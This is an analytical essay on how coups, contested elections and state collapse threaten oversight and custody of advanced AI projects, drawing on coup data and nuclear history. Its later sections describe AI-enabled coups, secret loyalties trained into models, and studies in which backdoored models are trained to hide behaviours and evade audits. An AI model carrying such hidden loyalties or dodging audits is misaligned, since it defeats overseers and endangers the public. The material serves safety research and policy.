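# Political instability and AI risk: keeping AI development safe through a change of government or a coup

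## What a change of government or a coup puts at risk in an AI project

Political instability creates AI risk because the safety of an advanced AI system depends partly on people and rules outside it, including inspectors who can examine the system, officials who can order it stopped, and courts that decide who those officials are. A coup, a contested election or the collapse of a state can stop any of these from functioning while the system keeps running. AI projects, the organisations that build the most capable AI systems, have the most at stake.

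Few people have written about this directly. One exception is *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a single US-led effort to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. It advises the project to plan for the theft of its models by a foreign state and for a power grab by its own insiders, in about as much detail as the United States once put into its general plan for nuclear war. Most other evidence comes from research on coups and from nuclear weapons programmes, some of which went through attempted coups and, in the Soviet case, the collapse of the state.

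### Kinds of upheaval

Upheavals differ in how much of the ordinary chain of command survives them. A lawful handover that reverses policy is at the mild end. For example, a new government wins an election, dismisses the head of an AI testing agency and lets a safety agreement expire, and nobody doubts its right to do so. Mistakes can still happen during a lawful handover. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) reports that in May 1981 the newly elected French president, François Mitterrand, left the nuclear launch codes at home in the suit he had worn the day before.

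In a disputed succession, two or more parties claim the lawful authority to give orders. Soldiers and civil servants still turn up for work, but they disagree about whom to obey. As the Soviet Union broke up, Ukrainian officers mistakenly received an order to swear loyalty to Russia, and the leadership in Kiev responded by blocking the removal of tactical nuclear weapons from Ukraine.

In a self-coup, a leader already in office tries to take powers that the constitution denies them. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) counts 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times, classify South Korea's brief martial law of December 2024 as a self-coup. President Yoon Suk Yeol sent troops to the National Assembly, but the 190 members who reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon's failure was unusual, since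 by Chin and Wright's count more than four in five self-coups by elected leaders succeed, compared with about half of ordinary coups.

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive. Most researchers start from this definition, which leaves out mass revolutions, plots that are never attempted and self-coups. Foreign backing does not disqualify an event, so the overthrow of Iran's prime minister in 1953 counts despite the CIA's part in it. Powell and Thyne call a coup successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

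State collapse and foreign occupation can disrupt oversight of an AI project more than a coup does. Ministries usually reopen after a coup with most of the same staff, but a collapse may leave no overseer, and an occupying army owes no allegiance to the laws under which the old overseers worked.

### What an AI project consists of and who holds it

The most portable part of an AI project is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, puts the weights of the largest openly released models at about one terabyte, which fits on one consumer hard drive. Developers also save many intermediate versions during training and store them on different machines, and no one can yet prove that every copy is gone.

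The seven-day test of a successful coup is therefore a poor guide to the danger. The plotters who detained the Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 count as failures because they lasted only three days. Yet according to an account that Sokolski and Tertrais cite, they at one point held all three of the briefcases from which Soviet leaders could authorise a nuclear launch. Yoon's martial law lasted long enough to send a terabyte over a one-gigabit connection, which takes a little over two hours if nothing blocks the transfer.

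Compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them, is much harder to carry off. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone had about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The developers of the best-known models often rent their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Actual control is therefore split. The developer holds the passwords, the cloud company holds the building, and whichever government controls the territory can send in police.

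The remaining parts of a project are harder to count. Training data and research code are stored on the same company and cloud servers as the weights. The staff know how to make everything work, and they can resign, flee or give in to threats. A project also includes its running systems, the copies of a model serving customers at any moment. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 about half of OpenAI's compute went to serving roughly a billion users, so switching a project off in a crisis would disrupt many people outside the company.

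The last part at risk is the overseers, the people and bodies with the power to inspect the project and stop it. Some are inside the project, such as a safety team or a board. Others are outside it, such as agencies, legislators and courts, and these are the only part that a change of government replaces directly.

A government can intervene in an AI project even when a private company owns it. In June 2026, after officials learned of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, the US government imposed export controls so strict that the company took models offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's analysis *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* adds that the Commerce Department withdrew the controls almost 20 days later, in return for early government access to new models among other things, and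 kept the right to reimpose them. This happened without any political upheaval, and critics quoted by Axios complained that Washington was governing the most advanced AI by emergency intervention, without a clear process. A successor government inherits the same power, with very little procedure to restrain its use.

An earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of AI raised the same issue. Tsiphorah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argues that the dispute was about who ultimately controls capabilities that private companies build and the state depends on, and that the ethics of military AI were secondary. That question can stay open for years in a stable country, but someone may settle it within hours during a coup.

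### Three kinds of harm

Oversight can lapse without anyone intending it. In January 1995, three years after the end of the Soviet Union, Norway notified Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket. The notice got lost in the post-Soviet bureaucracy and never reached the duty officers, and the launch set off Russia's emergency nuclear command system. Russia still had a procedure for passing on such warnings, but no one discovered that it had stopped working until the rocket was launched.

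Custody can also pass to the wrong hands through theft, through seizure, or because a new ruler inherits the building. People can also act in haste, often for good reasons. After rebels in Azerbaijan tried to storm a base holding nuclear weapons in January 1990, Soviet commanders pulled tactical weapons out of the smaller republics in a rushed and partly improvised operation. This kept the weapons from the rebels, but as the political scientist Peter Feaver points out in a chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais's book, it also left poor inventories and overcrowded stores.

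A hypothetical case shows how one of these harms can lead to another. Two candidates claim to have won a presidential election. Each names a director for the agency that inspects a leading AI company, and the inspectors stop work until they know who can sign their warrants. An officer then brings the company a letter from one claimant's defence ministry, asking for a copy of the model weights "for safekeeping". The company would normally call the agency, but nobody there will speak on its behalf. Fearing that the officer will return with soldiers, the chief executive tells two engineers to send the weights overnight to a contractor abroad. They skip the second signature that company rules require and turn off logging because it slows the transfer.

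On Monday a court names the winner and the inspectors return. They learn of an unrecorded copy at a firm they have no power to enter, and they cannot establish whether the contractor made others. The gap in oversight led people to act in haste, and in their haste they transferred custody. Because of the stray copy, oversight is now weaker than it was before the election, possibly permanently, although nobody wanted to steal anything.

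In that scenario, political upheaval harms the AI project. AI can also make it easier to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes, for instance, leaders who replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The two problems overlap when a project is valuable enough to motivate a coup, but they call for different precautions. Checking a model for hidden loyalties doesn't help if a project's inspectors have lost their legal standing.

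### The always/never dilemma

The central difficulty is what nuclear planners call the always/never dilemma. *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Feaver, 2017), testimony to a US Senate committee, explains that a nuclear weapon must always work when the rightful authority orders its use, since an enemy who thinks the arsenal can be disabled has a reason to strike first. The weapon must also never work for anyone else, or by accident. Steps that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet. For example, giving local commanders advance permission to fire protects against a surprise attack on the capital, but raises the chance that a confused or disloyal commander will fire.

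In practice, states have often put making sure their weapons always work when ordered ahead of preventing unauthorized use. In 1960 a committee of the US Congress found that the only protection for some American nuclear weapons in Europe was one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The discovery led to locks that keep a warhead inert until someone enters a code.

For an AI project, "always" means that lawful overseers can inspect the systems and stop them at any time, and that services the public relies on keep running. "Never" means that no one else can use, copy or command the systems. Here too, measures that serve one goal can undermine the other. If five officials in different cities can each shut a model down, at least one of them will probably be reachable during a coup, but the plotters also have five people they can threaten. Backup copies of the weights protect against sabotage but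 give a thief more places to look.

AI projects differ from nuclear arsenals in how quickly they must be ready. An arsenal has to be ready within minutes because of the fear of a first strike, whereas much AI work could stop for a week without inviting an attack. AI projects therefore have more room to lean towards "never", meaning no unauthorised use. They need that room because a model, unlike a warhead, can be in many places at once.

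Upheaval makes the dilemma worse because it can become unclear who holds "rightful authority". War on the Rocks describes the "always" half in terms of orders from a legitimate authority, but codes and signatures can confirm only which office an order came from. In a self-coup, an order may be both authentic and illegal. Feaver ranks people as more important than rules, and rules as more important than hardware. Feaver also warns of a "paradox of control", in which superiors tighten restrictions until subordinates can no longer do their jobs and quietly find ways around the restrictions, as the engineers who skipped the second signature did.

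### Where the question came from

In a 1978 article on the "nuclear coup d'état", Lewis Dunn observed that most of the countries then likely to seek the bomb had a history of coups or coup attempts, and suggested that access to nuclear weapons in such places could become a prize, a source of power and bargaining leverage. Leonard Spector's *Going Nuclear* (1987) reached four conclusions on the subject, which Tertrais summarises in the first chapter of the 2013 book. Nuclear weapons can change hands when control of the territory around them shifts. A radical government could plausibly come to power and inherit them. Preventing the inheritance would be costly and sometimes impossible. No radical government had yet inherited such weapons, but the main elements of the scenario already had precedents.

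Pakistan's army took power in 1999, about a year and a half after the country's nuclear tests. The coup was bloodless, but the Carnegie Endowment (1999) warned that later revolts there could involve nuclear arms. Tertrais judges that events since 1987 have proved Spector right. By Tertrais's count, four of the nine states that built nuclear weapons have gone through political crises that affected the weapons' security or control.

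Spector's first conclusion applies well to data centres, because they stay where they are, but poorly to model weights, because they can be copied. A faction can get a copy without winning the territory where the weights are stored, and a government that loses that territory may keep one. Unlike a bomb, the same model can therefore end up with several groups.

### Reasons for doubt

No working nuclear weapon is known to have passed to an unauthorised owner since 1945, despite coups, a cultural revolution and the break-up of a superpower. This record can be used to argue that the danger is overstated. Feaver describes a long argument between optimists, who expect new nuclear states to look after their weapons because the stakes are obvious, and pessimists, who expect accidents and improvisation. The case studies give some support to both sides, though Feaver finds that the Soviet one in particular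 favours the pessimists. Feaver also borrows the political scientist Scott Sagan's comparison with a passenger who survives a flight on which the engines failed and is glad to be alive, but does not praise the aircraft.

A more specific reason not to rely on that record for AI is that it concerns physical objects, and the record on information is worse. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan copied three warhead designs, and at least one of them reached Libya. Model weights are more like those designs than like warheads, but they are easier to use once stolen. Whoever obtains a warhead design still has to build the bomb, while stolen weights will run on any sufficient set of chips.

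A second doubt is that private companies may outlast governments, and there is some truth in this. When Soviet military budgets collapsed, officers' loyalties began to shift to whoever could pay them, and a company with foreign customers can keep paying its staff through a national crisis. But if the company survives a coup and its inspectors are gone, its project continues without oversight. The events of June 2026 also suggest that a government can reach a company quickly when it wants to.

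The third doubt, and the hardest to set aside, is that a change of government can improve oversight. The old overseers may have been negligent, or the sitting leader may be the one breaking the law. The closest historical evidence comes from China. Mark Stokes, in the same 2013 collection, argues that China's rulers centralised warhead storage under close party control because they remembered the Cultural Revolution. Feaver adds that this arrangement separates the people who guard the warheads from those who would fire them. This is only one case, and the improvement came after the danger had passed. In October 1966, at the height of the turmoil, China's new missile force fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas, partly to show its revolutionary spirit.

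## Estimating how exposed a project is

Preparing a project for upheaval starts with a rough estimate of how likely upheaval is and what it would affect. This involves listing the project's assets by country, finding out how often power changes hands irregularly in each country, and judging what each kind of upheaval would do to each asset. The estimate will be imprecise, but it can show which risks are large and which assumptions matter most.

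### Where the assets are

Chips are the easiest asset to locate. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that about 75% of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025, and less than 5% were in the European Union. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known large AI sites in operation.

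Epoch AI's estimates run to the end of 2025, but they sort chips by owner, not location. An American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi counts as American by owner and Emirati by location. An estimate of exposure needs both facts, because local soldiers can enter the building and officials in Washington can give orders to the owner.

The Gulf's share could grow quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the returns on a data centre in ten countries, and the United Arab Emirates came first, just ahead of the United States, mainly because of speed. A major project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The ranking doesn't account for the 2026 war with Iran, in which an Iranian drone struck an Amazon data centre. But even when the researchers assumed a long war, with a year's delay, higher building costs and expensive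 insurance, returns in the Emirates were only 7.8% below the American level. Political risk alone may therefore not keep companies away. Since a site takes about two years to build, a list of assets can go out of date well before the end of the period a five-year estimate covers.

New chips come from countries that host little of the world's compute. TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that goes with them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. An upheaval in one of these countries would not affect weights stored in Texas, but it could cut off replacement chips, and data centres replace their chips and servers every three to six years. Taiwan's main danger is an attack or blockade by China, which coup statistics don't cover. South Korea had gone more than four decades without a coup when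 its president declared martial law in 2024.

Weights are harder to locate, because only the developer knows where all the copies are. But a data centre can't serve a model without having the weights on its own machines, so every country that hosts a running system probably holds at least one copy.

### How often coups happen

Brewer (2026) counts more than 490 coup attempts since 1950 in *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a Council on Foreign Relations guide for US policymakers that draws on Powell and Thyne's data. About half succeeded. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses the same dataset, gives 245 removals of leaders by coup up to 2024. Over roughly 12,000 country-years since 1950 (about 160 countries over 76 years), the average country has had about a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and a 2% chance of a successful one.

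The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, has a much longer list of 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026. It includes 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never reached an attempt. The success rate is 54% of attempts, or 41% of all events if the conspiracies are counted. Neither figure gives the chance that a new plot will succeed, because the list leaves out plots that nobody discovered.

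Totals like these depend heavily on what researchers decide to count. The Cline Center added 94 events in January 2025 and 67 in February 2026. Of these 161 events, 113 came from re-examining other researchers' data, including 66 that Powell and Thyne had considered and discarded. In August 2026, Powell and Thyne announced that "substantial revisions" to their own data were coming.

Events in Niger that month show how hard it can be to decide what counts as a coup attempt. On 29 August, soldiers fought forces loyal to the ruling junta in the capital for several hours. Powell and Thyne provisionally coded this as a coup attempt, and allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) also describes an apparent attempt to seize power. But ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) calls it a mutiny by young soldiers.

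The coup rate also changes over time. Quartz's *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful* reported that coup attempts became less common after the Cold War. In the decade before 2021, the world averaged about one successful coup a year, according to a summary of Powell and Thyne's data in the Noon Post. That is about 0.5% per country per year, a quarter of the long-run average. There were five successful coups in 2021, four in Africa and one in Myanmar. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, reports military takeovers in 11 countries since 2020, including Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025.

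### What predicts a coup

Coups cluster in certain countries, so a worldwide average is a poor estimate of the risk in any one country. Brewer reports that most scholars see a history of coups as the strongest structural warning sign. One coup makes the next seem more normal. Leaders who fear a coup also sideline powerful officers and set up rival guard units, which can provoke the challenge they were trying to prevent.

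LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, by four master's students, tests many possible predictors using data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. Military influence in government was the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next. Predicted risk was about ten percentage points higher in countries that had had a coup in the previous five years. Economic growth, inflation and poverty were weak predictors on their own. More than 90% of coups took place in non-democracies, and regimes that held elections but rigged them were especially vulnerable. Krishnarajan writes in *Economic growth and coup attempts* that coup attempts happen almost exclusively in developing countries.

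The countries with the most compute mostly lack these warning signs, but they can still have irregular changes of power. In the Gulf monarchies, the threat comes from inside the ruling family. Brewer cites Qatar in 1995 as a palace coup, in which one faction of a ruling group displaces another. China is most vulnerable during succession. Brewer lists the lack of an agreed succession plan as a risk factor in personalised systems, and cites China after Mao's death in 1976 as a case that ended in a bargain among the elite. An estimate for a Chinese project should therefore include the chance that the leader dies or leaves office without a clear successor, even if the chance of a coup is close to zero.

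The LSE model also missed the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of government buildings in Brazil two years later. The students explain that a model built on structural conditions cannot detect crises that grow out of political rhetoric and the erosion of electoral norms. This limitation matters a great deal for AI because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

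Comparing a country with its own past can reveal trouble that a ranking of countries would miss. In 2024 the model gave Haiti a coup probability of only about 0.3, but this was well above Haiti's usual level. The students report that a coup followed within weeks. A project can likewise revise its estimate whenever a host country's risk rises sharply, even if it was low before.

### Rich and long-established democracies

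In *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, Treisman (2023) concludes from historical data that the probability of democratic breakdown in the United States is "extremely low". He explains in Good Authority that no democracy has failed with an income above $22,000 per person or after lasting 65 years, and the United States is well past both thresholds. In the same article, he estimates that the country's annual risk of breakdown peaked at almost 1 in 25 in the nineteenth century.

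These thresholds are less informative than they look because they are set at the income of the richest democracy that has failed so far, which guarantees that no past failure lies above them. Kaufman's *Democratic Resilience in the United States* recalls an earlier version, set at the income Argentina had reached before its 1976 coup. The real evidence is the number of years that richer democracies have survived. Under the statistical rule of three, if something has not happened in N trials, one can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/N. If rich democracies have survived for a total of 1,000 country-years, to take a round figure, their annual risk of breakdown is probably below 0.3%. Even this may be too reassuring, since the rule assumes independent trials and these countries lived through the same decades, often as allies.

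Kaufman finds history less reassuring than Treisman does, and describes the United States as by far the wealthiest country to face a serious threat of democratic breakdown. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, published by the AFT, an American teachers' union, helps explain the disagreement. Using more than 100 statistical models, it finds that older democracies were almost immune to military coups in the twentieth century, but that age did little to protect democracies from recent erosion by their own elected leaders. A self-coup is therefore a more plausible danger to American AI projects than a military coup, but coup datasets mostly leave self-coups out.

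### Working out the odds

Suppose, for illustration, that a project has one site in a country where the chance of an irregular change of power is 2% a year. The chance of getting through five years without one is 0.98^5, or 90.4%, so the chance of at least one is 9.6%. If the project has three sites in three such countries, and their politics are unconnected, the chance of an irregular change of power in at least one of them rises to 26%. In general, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t), where p is the annual rate, n the number of sites and t the number of years.

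These results depend heavily on the assumption that the sites' risks are unconnected. If all three sites are in one country, an upheaval hits all of them or none, so the chance that at least one is hit and the chance that all three are hit are both 9.6%. If the sites are instead in different countries in one region, half of each site's risk might come from a shared cause, such as a war or a wave of coups. Compared with unconnected sites, the chance that at least one is hit then falls to 18%, but the chance that all three are hit rises from about 0.09% to 4.9%.

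Which of these numbers matters depends on the asset. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so secrecy depends on the chance that at least one site is hit, which rises with each extra site. Keeping a service or a shutdown system working depends on the chance that all sites are hit at once. Extra sites lower that chance if their risks are separate, so deciding how many to have involves the always/never dilemma.

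A more realistic project might have sites in the United States, Finland and a Gulf monarchy. The 0.3% ceiling can be used for the two rich democracies. The record for the Gulf is very thin. Qatar had a palace coup in 1995 and another attempt in 1996, and according to Quartz there was no further attempt anywhere in Western Asia until Turkey's in 2016. Counting the six Gulf monarchies from 1995 to 2015 gives two events in 126 country-years, or 1.6% a year. Starting the count in 1997 gives none. A figure of 1% is a reasonable compromise, though it measures coup attempts, while the 0.3% measures the breakdown of democracy.

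| Rates used | Connection between the three sites | At least one hit in five years | All three hit in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: 2% each | None | 26% | 0.09% |
| Invented: 2% each | Half the risk shared | 18% | 4.9% |
| Invented: 2% each | Same country | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Researched: 0.3%, 0.3%, 1% | None | 7.7% | 0.001% |
| Researched: 0.3%, 0.3%, 1% | One American owner | 7.7% | 1.5% |

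Without the Gulf site, the chance of at least one hit would be 3%, so that site accounts for more than half of the total. The last row assumes that one American company owns all three sites. An upheaval in Washington can then affect the two sites outside the United States through the company, as the export controls of June 2026 affected Anthropic's models. This raises the chance that all three are hit from about 1 in 90,000 to about 1 in 67. When one government has power over the owner, spreading sites across countries gives much less protection than it seems to.

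### What coup rates leave out

Lawful handovers are much more common than coups. The White House has changed parties after six of the nine presidential elections since 1992, and any five-year period includes at least one election. An American project should therefore expect at least a two-in-three chance of a lawful change of party within five years, compared with at most about a 1.5% chance of democratic breakdown.

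Coup rates also leave out invasions, revolutions and other violent exits. According to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, Archigos, a dataset of political leaders, records about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015. Coups account for more than half, but a sizeable minority had other causes. Insurance prices are a rough guide to the risk of war, and they change quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that cover against war damage in the Gulf became nineteen times more expensive after fighting with Iran began, reaching $5 million for $100 million of cover. Insurers add a margin for profit and fear, so 5% is not the probability of a loss, but it is well above any plausible coup rate for the region.

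### From likelihood to damage

The third step is a matter of judgement. The table below gives one view of the main effect each kind of upheaval would have.

| Upheaval | Model weights | Chips and data centres | Staff | Overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful handover | Little direct effect | New rules on exports, power or contracts | Lost contacts in government | New leaders, smaller budgets or narrower powers |
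| Disputed succession | Hurried copying or transfer | Conflicting orders | Disagreement over whom to obey | Paralysis until someone settles their authority |
| Self-coup | Demands for access with genuine official papers | Use by the leader through existing contracts | Pressure to comply or resign | Dismissal or capture |
| Coup | Theft or seizure in the first hours | Occupation by soldiers | Threats, detention or flight | Suspension, perhaps temporary |
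| Collapse or occupation | Abandoned copies, or seizure by the occupier | Damage, power cuts or seizure | Flight | No lawful overseer left |

One overall risk score would mislead, because the main threat can depend on what a project is protecting. Take an American project with a 67% chance of a lawful change of party over five years and a 1.5% chance of breakdown, and multiply those likelihoods by some invented guesses about damage. If one lawful handover in four seriously weakens oversight and every breakdown does, the handover contributes about 17 percentage points of risk to oversight and breakdown only 1.5. If weights leak in one handover in 1,000 but in half of all breakdowns, breakdown contributes about 0.75 points of risk to the weights and the handover less than 0.07. On these guesses, a project should prepare mainly for elections to protect its oversight and mainly for breakdown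 to protect its weights.

### What the nuclear record adds

Coup statistics cover all countries, including those with nothing as valuable as an advanced AI project. The closest comparison is with states that built nuclear weapons. In Sokolski and Tertrais's book, Tertrais counts four of nine such states as crisis cases: China, France, Pakistan and the Soviet Union (including Russia after it). He describes the other five, the United States, Britain, India, South Africa and North Korea, as much more stable. There is evidence that French officials in 1961 and Chinese officials in 1967 rushed to detonate a device because of threats to a test site.

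A sample of nine is too small to estimate the rate precisely. With four cases out of nine, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 79%. The count also omits Israel, which would make it four out of ten. The classification is debatable too. India counts as stable, although Indira Gandhi ruled by emergency decree from 1975 to 1977, soon after the country's first nuclear test.

The fraction also covers decades. By 2013, when the book came out, the nine states had held nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 380 years and had been through about five major crises while armed with them: France in 1961, China in 1966–68, the Soviet Union in 1991, Russia in 1993 and Pakistan in 1999. That is about 1.3% a year per state, close to the Gulf estimate above. Even this rate would be hard to justify for an American AI project, because the United States had no such crisis.

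The book's contributors also disagree about how dangerous the four cases were. Tertrais on France and Feroz Hassan Khan on Pakistan argue that instability put nuclear weapons at less risk than many people believed. The chapters on China and the Soviet Union are more worrying. Sokolski warns in the preface that each crisis was so unusual that drawing a list of specific policies from them would be a mistake.

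Two further differences limit the comparison with AI. States owned the weapons, so a fight over the state was also a fight over the arsenal. Private companies own most AI projects, and a new ruler would have to take control of them separately, by law or by force, which should make some crises less dangerous for AI than they were for nuclear weapons. But once every warhead was accounted for after a nuclear crisis, the danger of theft had passed. A model can be stolen by copying it, which leaves the original in place, so a record of AI crises compiled in the same way would probably miss some of the worst outcomes.

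## Making the project less useful to people who want to seize power

An AI project can attract upheaval as well as suffer it from outside, and exposure estimates don't account for this. Most plotters lack enough people willing to go along with them, and sufficiently capable AI could do those people's work. A project can reduce its appeal to plotters by making sure that nobody, including its chief executive and the head of state, can use its systems as a private workforce.

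### Why coups need other people

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), explains a coup as a coordination problem. Most officers don't want to fight their colleagues, so in a crisis they try to end up on the winning side, which is usually the one most other officers join. Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice.

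Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer gains 2 by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 4 by opposing one that succeeds, and loses 10 by joining one that fails. If p is the officer's estimate of the chance of success, joining is worth 2p − 10(1 − p) and opposing is worth −4p, so joining is better once p passes 10/16, or about 63%. Plotters therefore need to push enough officers past their thresholds at the same time, and each officer has to believe that the others are joining too. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this part of the theory to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, meaning things that everyone knows that everyone else knows.

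This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that the generals have already joined them. It also explains how the stronger side can lose. In August 1991 the plotters against Gorbachev had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

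Singh's critics think that loyalty and belief matter more than this. Orbach points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers were leaning towards a coup until the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered the army to put it down. In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured a television station and declared victory on air, but the president reached the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that one of Singh's own coups collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters. This dispute matters little for an AI project, because on either account a coup fails when enough people refuse to take part.

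### How AI could replace them

In an April 2025 Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as political strategy, hacking and weapons design.

One risk is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, which could develop in public view. An army might start replacing soldiers with AI because its rivals are doing so. Someone must then decide whom the systems obey, and a head of state who is formally commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to ask for obedience. The designers, under pressure to deploy quickly, train the systems to follow both the law and the leader without settling which comes first. When the leader later gives an illegal order, nobody in the ranks can refuse it. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson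 said it might be completely legal under current American law to program military robots to follow only the president.

Systems like these have no threshold in Singh's sense, since they obey regardless of the odds of success. A plotter would not need to control all of them either. Davidson suggests that controlling 10% could be enough if the other 90% were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

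A second way is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, which developers can train into an AI system. The most likely culprit is a senior executive, who could replace researchers with AI systems that follow instructions, then order those systems to make the next model secretly loyal and train it to pass the company's tests. That model would help build its successor and pass the loyalty on. Years later, an army might buy systems designed by one of its descendants. Even thorough testing by the army might miss the loyalty, because several generations of AI systems would have helped to hide it.

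Davidson knows of no weapons manufacturer that has staged a coup with its own products. A manufacturer would need soldiers to operate the weapons, and because armies buy from several companies, those companies would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons designed by one dominant AI company would remove both obstacles.

The remaining way a project could help someone seize power is by giving them exclusive access to powerful capabilities, which doesn't require a disloyal model. A company keeps its strongest system internal because releasing it would be dangerous, and limits which employees can use it. As AI takes over research, fewer employees need access at all. Eventually a handful of executives or officials have unrestricted use of a system far better than anything their opponents have. They can use it to find legal loopholes, plan political campaigns or break into military networks. Opponents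 would normally use AI to defend themselves, but theirs would be months out of date, which could be a very large gap if AI is speeding up AI research.

These routes also make one another easier. For example, someone with exclusive access to the best AI researchers could build a secret loyalty into an AI system that no outside auditor has the skill to find.

### How likely it is

When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked for the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10% and called the number "very made up". Davidson thought some steps were likely, such as a few companies coming to control extremely capable AI, but found perhaps two doubtful, namely that a leader would decide to do something egregious and that the plan would work technically. At 40% each, the chance of both is 16%, which Davidson treated as roughly 10%. Davidson then wondered whether the answer should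 be higher, because either a company or a president could make the attempt.

This is a judgement by someone who studies the problem full time, and it has no data behind it. Davidson also gave no time period, so the estimate can't be compared directly with the ceiling of 0.3% a year for democratic breakdown in rich countries. That ceiling also comes from decades in which every army consisted of people. Davidson thinks China and Russia are more exposed than the United States because their leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power.

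### Rules on legitimate use

The easiest precaution is to decide in advance what the systems will refuse to do. Forethought recommends that developers train models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone get around a project's security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. Contracts with governments can add limits, such as a ban on using AI for a party's political gain. A contract is harder to change or remove than a company policy because neither side can do so alone.

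These rules can fail because much of what a plotter needs looks like ordinary work. Lobbying is legal, and defenders also look for weaknesses in military networks so they can fix them. A model that handles one request at a time may help with every part of a plan that it would refuse as a whole. Forethought therefore wants developers to keep logs and look for patterns across many sessions, which helps only if the plotter can't fire the person reading the logs.

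Following the law is also difficult when the law is in dispute. Davidson suggested on AXRP that a model could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. Filan worried that this could make countries too stable, since the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agreed that this was a concern, and added that automating an army builds in some answer to such questions even if nobody chooses one. Developers can at least choose that answer deliberately, for instance by writing down what a model should do when the people instructing it may have lost their authority.

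Finally, people with enough access can train a rule out of a model. Technical staff often retrain models for their research, and employees may have access to versions with few safeguards. Forethought suggests putting those versions behind monitored interfaces, requiring several people to approve their use, or not making them at all.

### Audits for secret loyalties

In an alignment audit, researchers investigate whether a model has hidden objectives. They test auditing methods by planting an objective in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found the planted objective.

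In a later, larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models not to confess, then gave an AI auditor different tools and let it make ten guesses about each model. With conversation alone, at least one guess was correct in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generates many varied openings and lets the model continue the text, raised this to 58%. On the hardest models to audit, no tool improved on conversation by more than about two percentage points.

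Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a secret loyalty closer to what a plotter would want. They trained models of three sizes to encourage political violence and other extreme acts that would help one politician, but only when a user already seemed inclined to commit them. The models did this in about 70% of suitable test conversations and behaved normally elsewhere. The researchers then questioned the models in five ways, without looking at their internal workings.

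| Test | What the auditors had | How often they found the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, 2025 | A range of tools | 3 of 4 teams |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation only | 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Best tool | 58% of runs |
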